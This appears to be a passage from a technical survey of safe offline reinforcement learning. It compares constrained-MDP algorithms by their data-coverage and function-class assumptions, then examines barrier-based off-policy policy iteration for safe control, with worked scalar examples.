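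$$L(w;V,\lambda)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(r-\lambda c+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big)\Big]+\lambda(1-\gamma)d.$$

Apart from the variables being optimised, everything inside the second expectation comes from a single recorded transition, so the learner can estimate $L$ for any $w$, $V$ and $\lambda$ by averaging over the log. The learner chooses $w$ to maximise $L$, while an opponent chooses $V$ and $\lambda$ to minimise it. If the table $w\mu$ violates the flow balance in some state, the opponent can lower $L$ by changing $V$ there.

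The estimate is only as good as the weights allow. The coverage coefficient of a policy is its largest weight,

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{\nu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

In the two-action problem, the best safe policy plays A 20 per cent of the time. If the data contain A 1 per cent of the time, the ratio for A is 20. Among 1,000 records, about 10 show A, and each of these counts 20 times. Plain reweighting estimates this policy's cost as 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.063, compared with 0.013 if the policy had collected the data. Matching that accuracy takes about 25 times as many records. If the data never contain B, which every safe policy must play, the coefficient is infinite for every safe policy.

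A single rare pair can determine the largest ratio, so some analyses instead use the root mean square of $w$ over the data, which is about 2.2 in the example. The gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily large. If a policy plays an action with probability $p$ and the data contain it with probability $p^2$, the largest ratio is $1/p$, or 1,000 for $p=0.001$, but the root mean square never exceeds $\sqrt2$.

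Structure in the problem can also make up for missing records. Hong and Tewari assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and one version of their result requires the data to cover the optimal policy's average feature vector. An action that nobody recorded may then be covered if its features are a combination of recorded ones. For example, if the linear model holds, a learner could infer the effect of medium braking from records of light and hard braking.

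### DPDL, one record at a time

Chen and colleagues built DPDL (deviation-controlled primal-dual learning) for problems small enough to store as tables. $C^*$ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, and $\psi$ is the learner's guess at an upper bound for it. The optimal policy may need $\mathcal N=\min\{S+I,\,SA\}$ state-action pairs, where $A$ is the number of actions. Their definition of $C^*$ also limits the sum of the ratios to $\mathcal N C^*$, which reflects the small number of pairs in use.

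1. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in a first batch of records and so estimates $\mu$. It raises very small estimates to a fixed floor, to avoid dividing by zero.
2. It restricts the search to tables whose ratio to the estimated distribution is at most $\psi$ for every pair and whose ratios sum to at most $\mathcal N\psi$.
3. It tightens the cost limit, as the last section described.
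4. It draws records one at a time. Each record gives a noisy gradient of $L$, and the algorithm takes a small step down in $V$ and $\lambda$ and a small step up in the table. For $\lambda$ and the table these are mirror steps, which multiply each entry by a factor instead of adding to it, so the entries stay positive.
5. It averages the tables from all the steps and normalises the average in each state to get a policy.

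The second step controls the statistics. Without a cap, a single record of a rare pair could throw the whole estimate off.

With $\psi$ of the same order as $C^*$, and logarithmic factors left out, DPDL needs about

$$\frac{\mathcal N\,C^*}{\varphi^2(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

records to return a policy that, with high probability, violates no constraint and has a reward within order $\epsilon$ of the optimum. Here $\varphi$ is again the scaled safety margin. The result assumes independent records. If the data form one long run of a behaviour policy, the requirement grows by the square of the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the system takes to forget where it started.

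The theorem also requires Slater's condition to hold among the policies that the data cover, which makes the existence assumption of the last section an assumption about the dataset. A policy with a wide margin doesn't help the analysis if the data don't include the actions it takes.

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. In the worst case, about $\mathcal N C^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ records are necessary, which leaves a gap of a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the margin is treated as a constant. With fewer records, every algorithm has some problem on which it either loses more than $\epsilon$ of reward or violates the constraints by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data.

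Their hard problem shows why extra constraints require extra data. Each decision state has a neutral action and many pairs of risky ones. The first action in a pair is either slightly good or slightly bad, and the learner has to find out which. The second is always slightly bad, and the constraints force the learner to play it at least as often as the first. They also cap how often the learner may play any one pair. A good first action gains more than its partner loses, so the optimal policy uses every pair with a good first action. Because of the caps, the learner can't rely on one good pair and has to classify all of them from data in which each is rare.

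### When nobody knows the coefficient

The coefficient $C^*$ describes a policy that the learner has not yet found, so nobody can determine it directly from the data. Guessing too high is safe but calls for more data than necessary, since the required number of records grows in proportion to $\psi$.

Guessing too low reduces reward and weakens the safety guarantee. The returned policy is compared only with the best safe policy inside the cap, and Chen and colleagues can bound the safety violation only by the reward lost to the cap. In the two-action example, $\psi=10$ limits A to 10 per cent and the best reward to 0.1, which is 0.1 below the optimum. The theorem would then allow the cost to exceed its limit by 0.1, or half the limit. Playing A 10 per cent of the time is safe in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a safe policy in general.

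The adaptive version starts with a small $\psi$. After each run, it checks on the data whether the table roughly satisfies the flow balance and whether the policy is safe. If either check fails, $\psi$ must be below $C^*$. The algorithm keeps doubling $\psi$ until two runs in a row pass both checks and the reward hardly improves between them. In the example, starting at $\psi=5$ gives rewards of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the algorithm stops at $\psi=40$.

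The search can stop there because the best reward is a concave function of the cap. Each time the cap is loosened, the reward rises by at most as much per unit as it did the time before, until it stops rising at $C^*$. A tiny gain from the last doubling therefore limits all later gains. The final guess is at most $4C^*$ with high probability, so the search does not change the order of the sample size, but the learner must still know the margin.

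### Why the multiplier may need data on dangerous policies

DPDL adjusts $\lambda$ using the cost of the current table, $\sum w\mu c$, so it doesn't need to evaluate intermediate policies. The cap keeps this estimate accurate for every table in the search, including those no policy could produce. The ordinary loop from the first section adjusts $\lambda$ using $J_c(\pi)-d$, the current policy's true cost minus $d$, so it needs data on wherever that policy would go.

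*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) gave an early offline algorithm of this ordinary kind. Later papers call it MBCL. In each round, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current multipliers and then estimates that policy's cost by fitted Q evaluation. Fitted Q evaluation starts from an arbitrary $Q_0$, computes the target $c+\gamma Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$ for each record, fits a regression to these targets to obtain $Q_k$, and repeats the last two steps. The algorithm then raises the multipliers on the constraints that the policy broke. It stops when neither a new policy nor new multipliers could improve the Lagrangian by more than a set tolerance, and returns a mixture of all the policies so far.

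In the two-action problem, the best policy for any $\lambda$ below 1 always plays A. The algorithm needs this policy's cost to decide how far to raise $\lambda$, but the policy's coverage coefficient is 100, five times that of the optimum. The difference in coverage can be much larger with longer episodes, because a policy that ignores cost may head for states that no sensible operator ever entered.

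Le and colleagues therefore assume a bounded ratio for every sequence of policies, even one that switches policy at each step. They say this holds if the behaviour policy plays every action with at least some fixed probability and the transitions are random enough to spread the system over its states. It fails in their example of a deterministic "combination lock", where the number of samples needed grows exponentially. Good coverage can involve recording failures, as one of their tests shows. On a small grid of frozen lake with holes in it, they recorded 5,000 runs of a policy with random mistakes added, and set the cost limit at 0.1. That was about 75 per cent of the recorded policy's cost, so the recorded policy must have fallen in at a rate of about 0.13, which is harmless in a simulator.

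PDCA, the algorithm in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reverses the order by choosing the policy first and then setting the multiplier to the highest or lowest value in its range. The paper replaces the largest ratio with the root mean square of the ratio and makes weaker assumptions about the function class, but the data must still cover every candidate policy.

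The policy update only needs critics that are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, because the proof compares each new policy with the optimal one, which the data do cover. The multiplier's error, however, is a sum of terms $(\lambda_k-\lambda^*)(d-J_c(\pi_k))$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in round $k$. The first factor can have either sign, so neither underestimating nor overestimating the cost is always cautious. An underestimate can make the multiplier fall when it should rise, and an overestimate can make it rise when it should fall.

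Requiring the data to cover every policy is awkward for safety work because, as Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it would mean collecting data from every dangerous state and action. The primal-dual method DPDL needs the data to cover only the optimal policy and some strictly safe one, so their conjecture that primal-dual methods require coverage of every policy is too broad. They base the conjecture on offline learning in two-player games, which generally requires coverage of more than a single policy.

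### Replacing the multiplier with a reference policy

Wei and colleagues get around the difficulty by fixing $\lambda$ in advance. Their algorithm, WSAC, takes a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that it can query in any state, and updates the learned policy to increase

$$Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,\max\{0,\ Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,\pi_{\text{ref}})\}.$$

The algorithm penalizes only actions that look more dangerous than the reference policy's choice. It trains two critics, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, to make the learned policy look as bad relative to the recorded one as the data plausibly allow. Because there is no multiplier to adjust, the algorithm doesn't need an accurate cost for every intermediate policy, so the data need to cover only the reference policy.

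The behaviour policy always meets that requirement, because its ratio to its own data is 1 everywhere. A company with logs from careful human drivers can use those drivers as the reference without assuming anything further about coverage. When the behaviour policy isn't available, Wei and colleagues suggest imitating it from the data, which works well only with a large dataset.

In exchange, WSAC's guarantee is only relative to a reference policy. The learned policy's average cost per step exceeds the reference policy's by at most some estimation and optimisation errors plus $1/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ has to be 10,000 to reduce that last term to 0.01. If the reference policy breaks the cost limit, the learned policy can break it too without contradicting the theorem. WSAC therefore needs a known safe policy, whereas the existence assumption required only that one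 exist.

### Getting a policy out of the ratios

Methods based on density ratios can keep the original cost limit and need data that cover only the optimal policy. DPDL does this with tables. For large problems, the learner must choose $w$ from a class of functions, such as neural networks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues do this in *Safe and Efficient* with an algorithm called POCC. It loosens the flow balance and the cost limit by small amounts that reflect the uncertainty in the data, then runs gradient steps on $w$ and two multipliers. With enough iterations, both the reward loss and the violation are of order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$ for $n$ records.

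Once the learner has the ratio $w(s,a)$, it still needs the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ to compute its own policy, $\pi(a\mid s)\propto w(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)$. POCC assumes that $\pi_b$ is available. In the two-action example, the correct weights are 20 for A and about 0.81 for B. Multiplying them by the data shares of 1 and 99 per cent gives the correct, safe policy, which chooses A 20 per cent of the time. But if the learner overestimates A's share of the data by one percentage point, as 2 per cent, the same weights give a policy that chooses A about 34 per cent of the time and is well over the cost limit.

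Practical methods often avoid $\pi_b$ by weighted imitation, which fits a policy to the recorded actions and counts each record in proportion to $w$. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025; revised May 2026) gives an example where this can fail. There are two equally likely states. In one the action makes no difference, and in the other only one action earns a reward. The learner must choose between two policies, which earn 1/2 and 1/14. For every dataset size, the paper gives a ratio estimate from which the formula recovers an optimal policy, but weighted imitation on the actual log picks the worse policy at least a quarter of the time. This happens because the state where the action makes no difference favours the worse policy and the other state favours the better one by nearly the same amount, so chance determines which is picked.

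Ko and colleagues therefore make the policy one of the variables. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, uses two copies of the occupancy measure. The first is $w\mu$, which turns expectations into averages over the data. The second is whatever results from entering each state as the first copy implies and then acting according to $\pi$:

$$\nu(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,w(s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\Big].$$

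A multiplier $Q(s,a)$ penalises any difference between the copies. With a fixed starting state $s_0$, and with $Q(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's actions, the Lagrangian becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,Q(s_0,\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(r-\lambda c+\gamma Q(s',\pi)-Q(s,a)\big)\Big]+\lambda(1-\gamma)d.$$

The expression no longer contains the unknown $\mu$ and $\pi_b$, so the log is again enough to estimate every term. PDOCRL repeatedly improves $w$ and $\pi$ against the current $Q$ and $\lambda$, and chooses $Q$ and $\lambda$ to make the expression small. It then returns one of its policies at random. Hong and Tewari had already used a policy variable in this way for linear problems, but general function classes create a new difficulty.

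### Spurious saddle points

The algorithm looks for a saddle point, a set of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own. A saddle point solves the CMDP if both sides can choose freely, but it may not if each is restricted to a class of functions, even when the classes contain the right answer. Ko and colleagues call these false solutions spurious saddle points, and their simplest example uses the earlier Lagrangian with $V$.

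The discount factor is 1/2. From the start, the system moves either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever or to a second decision. The second decision leads either to a state that gives a reward of 4 per step forever or to one that gives no reward. At both decisions, action L reaches the rewarding state with probability 1/2, and action R with probability 1/4. Always choosing L is optimal. Under this policy, the first rewarding state and the second decision both have value 2, so the first action makes no difference as long as the second is L.

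A false table could have R at the start and all later time in the state that pays 1. No policy can produce this table, because R leads to the second decision three times out of four. The table has 0.1875 too much time in the paying state and 0.1875 too little at the second decision. But if the opponent's class contains only the optimal value function, which gives both places a value of 2, the two errors cancel and the false table scores 0.5, the same as the true optimum. The policy read from the table plays R at the start. It also plays R at the second decision, because the table has no entries there and the example's default is R. That policy is worth 0.625, and the best policy is worth 1.

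In the example, every policy satisfies the constraint, so only reward is lost. The example becomes a safety failure if the constraint instead requires the discounted average payment per step to be at least 0.4. The false table is still a saddle point, and its policy appears to average 0.5, but the true average is 0.3125.

Giving the opponent more functions fixes this. Under the bad policy, the second decision has a value of only 1. If the opponent may use that policy's value function, the errors no longer cancel, and the false table's score falls from 0.5 to 0.3125, exactly the value its policy actually achieves. The true optimum still scores 0.5, so the false table is no longer a saddle point. Ko and colleagues prove that this works in general, given Slater's condition, if the class contains every candidate policy's Q-function and certain weighted sums of that policy's reward and constraint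 Q-functions. It is not enough for the class to contain the optimal Q-function for every possible multiplier.

The requirement again involves every policy, but this time it applies to the function class, which must be able to represent the value of each one. Some engineers might rather need a large network than records of every way to crash, and for safety work the trade does seem a good one, since a larger network harms nobody. Still, the requirement is hard to check, and Ko and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough.

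The guarantee is approximate. With $n$ records, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are both at most of order $C^*/\sqrt n$, times a factor that depends on the size of the function classes.

### What each method takes for granted

The methods make different assumptions about the function class. Realizability means that the class contains the relevant functions, such as the Q-function of each policy. Completeness, which MBCL requires, means that applying one step of the Bellman recursion to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The PDCA paper points out that adding a function to the class can destroy completeness. POCC requires a different kind of completeness, in which a second class of functions can measure the flow error of every candidate ratio.

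| Method | Policies the data must cover | What the function classes must contain | Assumed known | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCL | Every sequence of policies | Bellman update of every function in the class | A cap on the multiplier | Close to the limit |
| PDCA | Every candidate policy | Q-function of every policy; density ratio of the optimum | Margin; a cap on the ratios | Close to the limit, or within it after tightening |
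| WSAC | The reference policy | Q-function of every policy; density ratio of the reference | Reference policy; a cap on the ratios | Close to the reference policy's cost |
| POCC | The optimal policy | Density ratio of the optimum; a flow-error function for every ratio | Behaviour policy; a cap on the ratios | Close to the limit |
| PDOCRL | The optimal policy | Q-function of every policy, with weighted sums; density ratio of the optimum | Margin; coverage coefficient | Close to the limit |

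The sample-size bounds also differ, growing as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ for PDCA and $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$ for MBCL. At $\gamma=0.99$ these terms differ by a factor of a trillion, though both bounds are worst-case and may be far from what typical problems require. The papers disagree about computational efficiency. Wei and colleagues call WSAC efficient because it has no inner loop for a multiplier. Ko and colleagues classify both WSAC and PDCA as inefficient because training the critics involves a min-max problem that nobody can solve efficiently for general function classes.

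Some quantities in the "assumed known" column are harder to obtain than others. The data distribution is the easiest, at least when there are few states and the learner can estimate it by counting. When the states are camera images, almost none occurs twice, so the learner has to fit a model of the behaviour policy. The margin is harder to obtain, because certifying a small one can take thousands of runs.

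The coverage coefficient is the hardest to set, since it depends on the unknown optimal policy. For tabular problems, DPDL's doubling scheme finds a workable value. PDOCRL has no such scheme and needs an upper bound from the start. Its error grows in proportion to that bound, so a bound twice as large as necessary requires four times the data for the same error. In its experiments, the PDCA paper treats the cap on the ratios as a setting to tune. Tuning usually means running the resulting policies and comparing them, which a learner confined to a fixed dataset can't do.

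## How does policy iteration learn from an admissible safe controller?

Control theorists start with a controller that settles the system at finite cost and keeps it inside the safe set, which most of the offline methods above do without. In return, they want every improved controller to keep the system in the safe set at every moment, which is a stronger requirement than a limit on expected cost. Policy iteration computes the current controller's cost, uses the result to build a better controller, and repeats. The off-policy version does all of this with data from one recorded run, so the intermediate controllers never have to run on the machine.

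### A barrier in the running cost

The method applies to systems of the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u,$$

which control theorists call affine in the input. The functions $f$ and $g$ may be nonlinear, but the input $u$ enters linearly. Without safety, the controller minimises the integral over all future time of $q(x)+u^\top R\,u$, where $q$ is zero only at the resting point and the positive definite matrix $R$ sets the price of control effort. The designer describes the safe set by a function $h$ that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge.

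Marvi and Kiumarsi (2021), in *Safe reinforcement learning*, add a barrier function $B(x)$ to the running cost, so that the price of a state rises without limit towards the edge. The article also forms a chapter of a dissertation, Marvi (2021), in *Safe Control Design for Uncertain Systems*, which uses the barrier

$$B(x)=-\log\frac{\beta h(x)}{\beta h(x)+1}.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty fade faster with distance from the edge, confining it to a thinner strip. At $h=1$, the barrier is 0.69 for $\beta=1$ and 0.01 for $\beta=100$. At $h=0.01$, it is 4.6 for $\beta=1$ and 0.69 for $\beta=100$.

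Marvi calls $B$ a control barrier function, a term that usually implies a limit on how fast the function may change along a trajectory. Checking that condition requires a model of the system, so Marvi drops it, arguing that $B$ dominates the cost near the edge of the safe set and the optimal controller will therefore reduce $B$ even without the condition.

The designer has to write down $h$, whereas CMDP methods learn where the danger is from recorded costs. The learner therefore has the boundary of the safe region without needing data from beyond it, but it doesn't have a model of the system's dynamics.

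A barrier that is positive everywhere, such as Marvi's, keeps adding $B(0)$ per second to the cost after the system settles at the resting point, so the total cost is infinite under every controller. With $\beta=100$ and $h(0)=1$ the added cost is about 0.01 per second, probably too small to matter in a numerical fit, but strictly speaking no finite value function exists. Subtracting $B(0)$ fixes this when the limits are symmetric. If the safe set extends further on one side than the other, the barrier's minimum generally lies away from the resting point, and the designer has to reshape the function. *Optimal Control for Constrained Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems Based on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a formulation whose minimum is guaranteed to lie at the origin, and reports that policy iteration then keeps its usual convergence and optimality.

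### Evaluation, improvement and the wrong start

Let $V_i(x)$ be the total future cost of controller $u_i$ from state $x$. Along a trajectory of $u_i$, the remaining cost falls at exactly the rate at which the system pays it:

$$\nabla V_i^\top\,(f+g\,u_i)=-\big(q+B+u_i^\top R\,u_i\big),\qquad V_i(0)=0.$$

Solving this equation for $V_i$ is policy evaluation. Policy improvement then picks, in each state, the input that minimises the running cost plus the rate of change of $V_i$. The input appears only in $u^\top R\,u+\nabla V_i^\top g\,u$, a quadratic, so the answer has a closed form:

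$$u_{i+1}=-\tfrac12 R^{-1}g^\top\nabla V_i.$$

The scalar system from the first section, $\dot x=x+u$ with running cost $x^2+u^2$ and no barrier, shows both steps. For a controller $u=-kx$, try $V=px^2$. Policy evaluation gives $2p(1-k)=-(1+k^2)$, so

$$p=\frac{1+k^2}{2(k-1)},$$

and the improved controller is $u=-px$. Each value $p$ is thus also the next gain. The controller stabilises the system if $k>1$.

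| Iteration | Value from starting gain 3 | Value from starting gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.500 | −1.250 |
| 2 | 2.417 | −0.569 |
| 3 | 2.414 | −0.422 |
| 4 | 2.414 | −0.414 |

Starting from a gain of 3, the iteration reaches the optimum, $1+\sqrt2\approx 2.414$, almost immediately. A gain of 0.5 is too weak to stabilise the system, so its true cost is infinite. The formula still returns −1.25, which is impossible because the cost is never negative. The improvement step then produces the controller $u=+1.25x$, which makes the state grow at rate 2.25 instead of 0.5.

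The iteration then converges to $1-\sqrt2$, the negative root of $p^2-2p-1=0$, whereas the optimum is the positive root. An algorithm that stops when its weights stop changing, as algorithms commonly do, would return this solution, and the resulting controller drives the state to infinity. Checking the sign of the value catches the error in this example. With many state variables and a fitted value function, the value must have the correct sign over a whole region.

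The admissible starting controller makes the cost finite, so that the solution of the evaluation equation really is a cost. Neural-network versions are also sensitive to how they start. *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning* (Vu, 2026) points out that random starting weights produce a random control signal, which can destabilise the system during learning. Some schemes relax the admissibility requirement. *Online Adaptive Optimal Control Algorithm Based on Synchronous Integral Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Zhao, 2021), for example, proposes one that updates the value and the controller at the same time.

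### The same two steps from recorded data

Both steps so far use $f$ and $g$. To remove them, suppose that some other input $u$, perhaps a cautious controller plus noise, drove the system while a logger recorded states and inputs. Write the dynamics as

$$\dot x=f+g\,u_i+g\,(u-u_i).$$

The rate of change of $V_i$ along the recorded trajectory then has two parts. The evaluation equation gives the part due to $f+gu_i$. The remainder is $\nabla V_i^\top g\,(u-u_i)$, and the improvement formula says that $\nabla V_i^\top g=-2u_{i+1}^\top R$. Integrating over an interval of length $T$ gives the off-policy equation:

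$$V_i(x_{t+T})-V_i(x_t)=-\int_t^{t+T}\!\big(q+B+u_i^\top R\,u_i\big)\,d\tau-2\int_t^{t+T}\!u_{i+1}^\top R\,(u-u_i)\,d\tau.$$

The change in value along the data equals minus the cost the current controller would accumulate in the recorded states, with a correction for the difference between the recorded input and the current controller's input. The equation does not contain $f$ or $g$. Its unknowns are $V_i$ and $u_{i+1}$, so solving it evaluates the current controller and improves it at the same time.

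Lee and Sutton (2017) present a general version of this scheme in *Integral Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space*, with one on-policy and four off-policy methods. They prove that each new policy is admissible and no worse than the last, that the sequence converges to the optimum, and that the on-policy and off-policy forms are equivalent. *Optimal Regulation of Nonlinear Input-Affine Systems* (2025) describes an older, partly model-free procedure for linear systems with quadratic costs. It starts from a stabilising policy and adds a noise signal to the current policy in every iteration.

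To solve the equation, the learner writes $V_i$ and $u_{i+1}$ each as a weighted sum of chosen features of the state. Every interval then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, and with enough intervals the learner finds the weights by least squares. It then replaces $u_i$ with $u_{i+1}$ and solves again with the same data. The algorithm in *A Novel Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Continuous-Time H$\infty$ Control Problem* (2024) likewise collects the data once and reuses them until the values stop changing.

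That paper also includes an adversary who disturbs the system. Its algorithm requires the log to contain the disturbance because, in the off-policy equation, the effect of anything that pushes the system without appearing in $u$ ends up in the fitted value. An unrecorded gust of wind, for example, biases the result.

### Why a steady controller makes poor data

In the scalar example, let the recorded input be $u=-3x+e$, where $e$ is added noise. For one interval, write $I=\int x^2\,d\tau$ and $E=\int xe\,d\tau$. If the current gain is $k$ and the unknown next gain is $k'$, the off-policy equation becomes

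$$(-4I+2E)\,p=-(1+k^2)\,I+2k'\big[(k-3)\,I+E\big].$$

Without noise, $E=0$. In the first iteration $k=3$, so $k'$ drops out and the data give $p=2.5$ but no improved controller. With $k=2.5$, every interval gives the same equation, $4p-k'=7.25$, so collecting more noise-free data can't determine both $p$ and $k'$.

A single interval with $E=I/2$ is enough to fix this. For $k=3$ it gives $-3p=-10+k'$, and substituting $p=2.5$ from the noise-free interval gives the correct next gain, $k'=2.5$. The correction for the gap matters because a learner that treated the noisy interval as ordinary on-policy data would leave out $k'$ and get $p=3.33$ instead of $2.5$.

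The noise must also be large compared with the measurement error. Suppose the measured running cost in the noisy interval is 1 per cent too low. With $E=I/2$, the next gain is 2.4, which is harmless. With $E=0.03\,I$, it is 0.83, and the new controller no longer stabilises the system. Keeping the noise small for safety during data collection may therefore lead to a dangerous controller.

Data from a stabilising controller also cannot correct for an inadmissible starting policy. If the iteration starts from $k=0.5$, the same two intervals, recorded under a stabilising controller, give $p=k'=-1.25$, as the model-based formula did. So the method needs a behaviour policy that is safe to run and a starting target policy that is admissible. One controller usually serves as both, but having safely recorded data meets only the first requirement.

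The data must generally make the least-squares matrix invertible by a comfortable margin. Control theorists traditionally require persistent excitation, meaning that the signals keep varying in every relevant direction for as long as learning continues. Guo and Zhao's method requires this. With stored data, variation over a finite period can be enough. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to estimate a model's unknown parameters, and requires the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix to be positive. Its method replaces an old record with a new one only if that eigenvalue rises by a set proportion.

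This requirement concerns features, whereas the coverage coefficient compares how often a policy and the data visit each state-action pair. If the true value function is a weighted sum of the chosen features, varied data from a small region determine it everywhere. Otherwise, the matrix can be well-conditioned even when the fitted value is badly wrong near a boundary that the recorded run never approached.

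### Does each new controller inherit safety?

Nobody has tested the intermediate controllers on the machine, so their safety has to come from a proof. The argument begins by asking how the old value $V_i$ changes when the new controller $u_{i+1}$ drives the system. Substituting the improvement formula into the evaluation equation gives

$$\dot V_i=-\big(q+B+u_{i+1}^\top R\,u_{i+1}\big)-(u_{i+1}-u_i)^\top R\,(u_{i+1}-u_i).$$

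The bracketed term is the new controller's running cost. Under the new controller, the old value $V_i$ therefore decreases at least as fast as this cost accumulates. Integrating over all time shows that the new controller's total cost cannot exceed the old value, so $V_{i+1}\le V_i$. Since $V_i$ is positive and keeps decreasing along the trajectory, the state also converges to the equilibrium.

The safety argument also relies on the value being infinite at the edge of the safe set. The value starts finite and only falls, so the state can never reach that edge. If one controller is safe, the next one is too, so every controller in the sequence is safe as long as the first one is.

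The weak point is the claim that the value is infinite at the edge. The barrier is infinite there, but the value is the barrier's integral over time, and the integral of a logarithm up to its singularity is finite. Take Marvi's barrier with $\beta=1$ and a car that drifts towards the lane edge at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. The barrier's integral over the drift is $2\log 2\approx 1.39$. The car can therefore reach the edge with a finite value, and the inequality for $\dot V_i$ no longer applies there, because $V_i$ is undefined on the other side.

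The scalar system shows the same thing exactly. Let the safe set be $|x|<1$ and the barrier $-\log(1-x^2)$, which is zero at the resting point. For the starting gain of 3, policy evaluation gives

$$V(x)=2.5\,x^2+\frac12\int_0^x\frac{-\log(1-s^2)}{s}\,ds.$$

At the edge this equals $2.5+\pi^2/24\approx 2.91$. The barrier is infinite and the value is not.

In this example, the improved controller stays inside the safe set despite the gap in the proof. It applies $u=-2.5x+\log(1-x^2)/(4x)$, so at $x=0.9$ it pushes back with 2.71 instead of the 2.25 it would use without a barrier, and at $x=0.999$ with 4.05 instead of 2.50. The slope of the value grows without bound near the boundary, although the value itself stays bounded. But the extra push grows slowly, and a real actuator has a maximum force.

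A steeper barrier keeps the new controller safe. If $B$ grows like $1/h$ near the edge of the safe set and $h$ changes at a bounded rate, any trajectory that reaches the edge accumulates infinite cost, because the integral of $1/h$ diverges. The new controller's cost can't exceed the previous controller's value at the starting state, which is finite, so its trajectory never reaches the edge. In the scalar example, replacing the logarithm with the barrier $x^2/(1-x^2)$ makes the value go to infinity at the edge.

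In discrete time the logarithm is enough. The total cost is a sum that includes the barrier at the current state, so the value is at least as large as the barrier and becomes infinite wherever the barrier does. The guarantee covers only the sampled moments, and a fast system can leave the safe set and return between two samples. The program must also assign infinite cost to every state outside the safe set, because Marvi's formula, evaluated naively, gives a negative cost once $h$ drops below $-1/\beta$. For $\beta=10$ and $h=-0.2$ it gives $-\log 2$, a small reward for being well outside the safe set.

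Every version of the argument also assumes exact solutions, which a learner with finite data doesn't have. Suppose the applied controller differs from the exact $u_{i+1}$ by an error $\delta$. Repeating the calculation with the applied controller's running cost in the bracket adds a term $+\delta^\top R\,\delta$ to $\dot V_i$. The new controller is then guaranteed to be an improvement only if this term stays smaller than $(u_{i+1}-u_i)^\top R\,(u_{i+1}-u_i)$. The steps $u_{i+1}-u_i$ shrink as the iteration converges, but the error generally doesn't, so this condition eventually fails.

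In the scalar example without a barrier, policy iteration lowers the gain by 0.083, from 2.5 to 2.417. If an error of the same size lowers it further to 2.333, the new controller has exactly the same cost as the old one, and any larger error in that direction makes it worse. The system remains stable because the running cost leaves a large margin for error. That margin shrinks to zero near the resting point, where the running cost goes to zero, so many analyses with neural networks prove only that the state ends up in a small region around it. Near the edge of the safe set, the large running cost helps, but the value function is steepest and hardest to fit there.

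### From lane keeping to safe Q-learning

Marvi and Kiumarsi assume a stabilisable system with a smooth drift $f$ and offer proofs that successive improvement yields both optimality and safety. They present the off-policy form as a way to learn the optimal safe policy from data collected by a safe, possibly conservative one. They test the method on a simulated lane-keeping task, comparing the car's sideways displacement with and without the barrier. Marvi also allows safe sets that exclude the resting point, to cover conflicts between safety and performance. Such conflicts are realistic, since traffic may not permit a car's target speed. But $q$ is then nonzero at every safe state, so the total cost is infinite with or without a barrier, and no controller is admissible in the standard sense.

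Jha and Kiumarsi (2025) extend the approach to discrete-time systems in *Off-policy safe reinforcement learning for nonlinear discrete-time systems*. Jha sets out the theory in the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Provable Guarantees*, assuming that at least one policy is both admissible and safe and that the system starts strictly inside the safe set. Under these assumptions, Jha states that the barrier stays bounded at every iteration, the state never leaves the safe set, every controller in the sequence stabilises the system, and the sequence converges to the optimal safe controller.

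For the theorem to hold, the initial policy must be safe from every starting state the theorem covers, so all of these states must lie in the policy's feasible set. Being strictly inside the safe set is not enough. The car in the first section was strictly inside it but could no longer stop before the wall.

Jha's version also replaces the change in value over one step with a second-order expansion around the current state. The expansion is exact for a quadratic value function, but a barrier makes the value far from quadratic. For instance, expanding $-\log(1-x)$ around $x=0.5$ gives about 3.1 at $x=1.2$, which is past the edge, where the true value is infinite. An improvement step that minimises the expansion can therefore choose an input that an exact step would rule out. The off-policy equation on the slides is approximate too. For $x_{k+1}=ax_k+bu_k$ with value $px^2$, it omits the term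 $p\,b^2(u-u_i)(u+u_i-2u_{i+1})$ from the exact change in value. The term's relative size shrinks with the sampling interval, so the omission matters little for a fast controller.

The test is again a simulated car on a curved road, with four state variables (sideways displacement and velocity, heading error and its rate of change) and steering as the input. The value function has 13 features and the controller has 4, so the learner needs at least 17 data points. The slides list this as a condition for a unique solution, but it is only a minimum, as the noise-free data in the scalar example showed. The plots label the run with the barrier "safe" and the run without it "unsafe".

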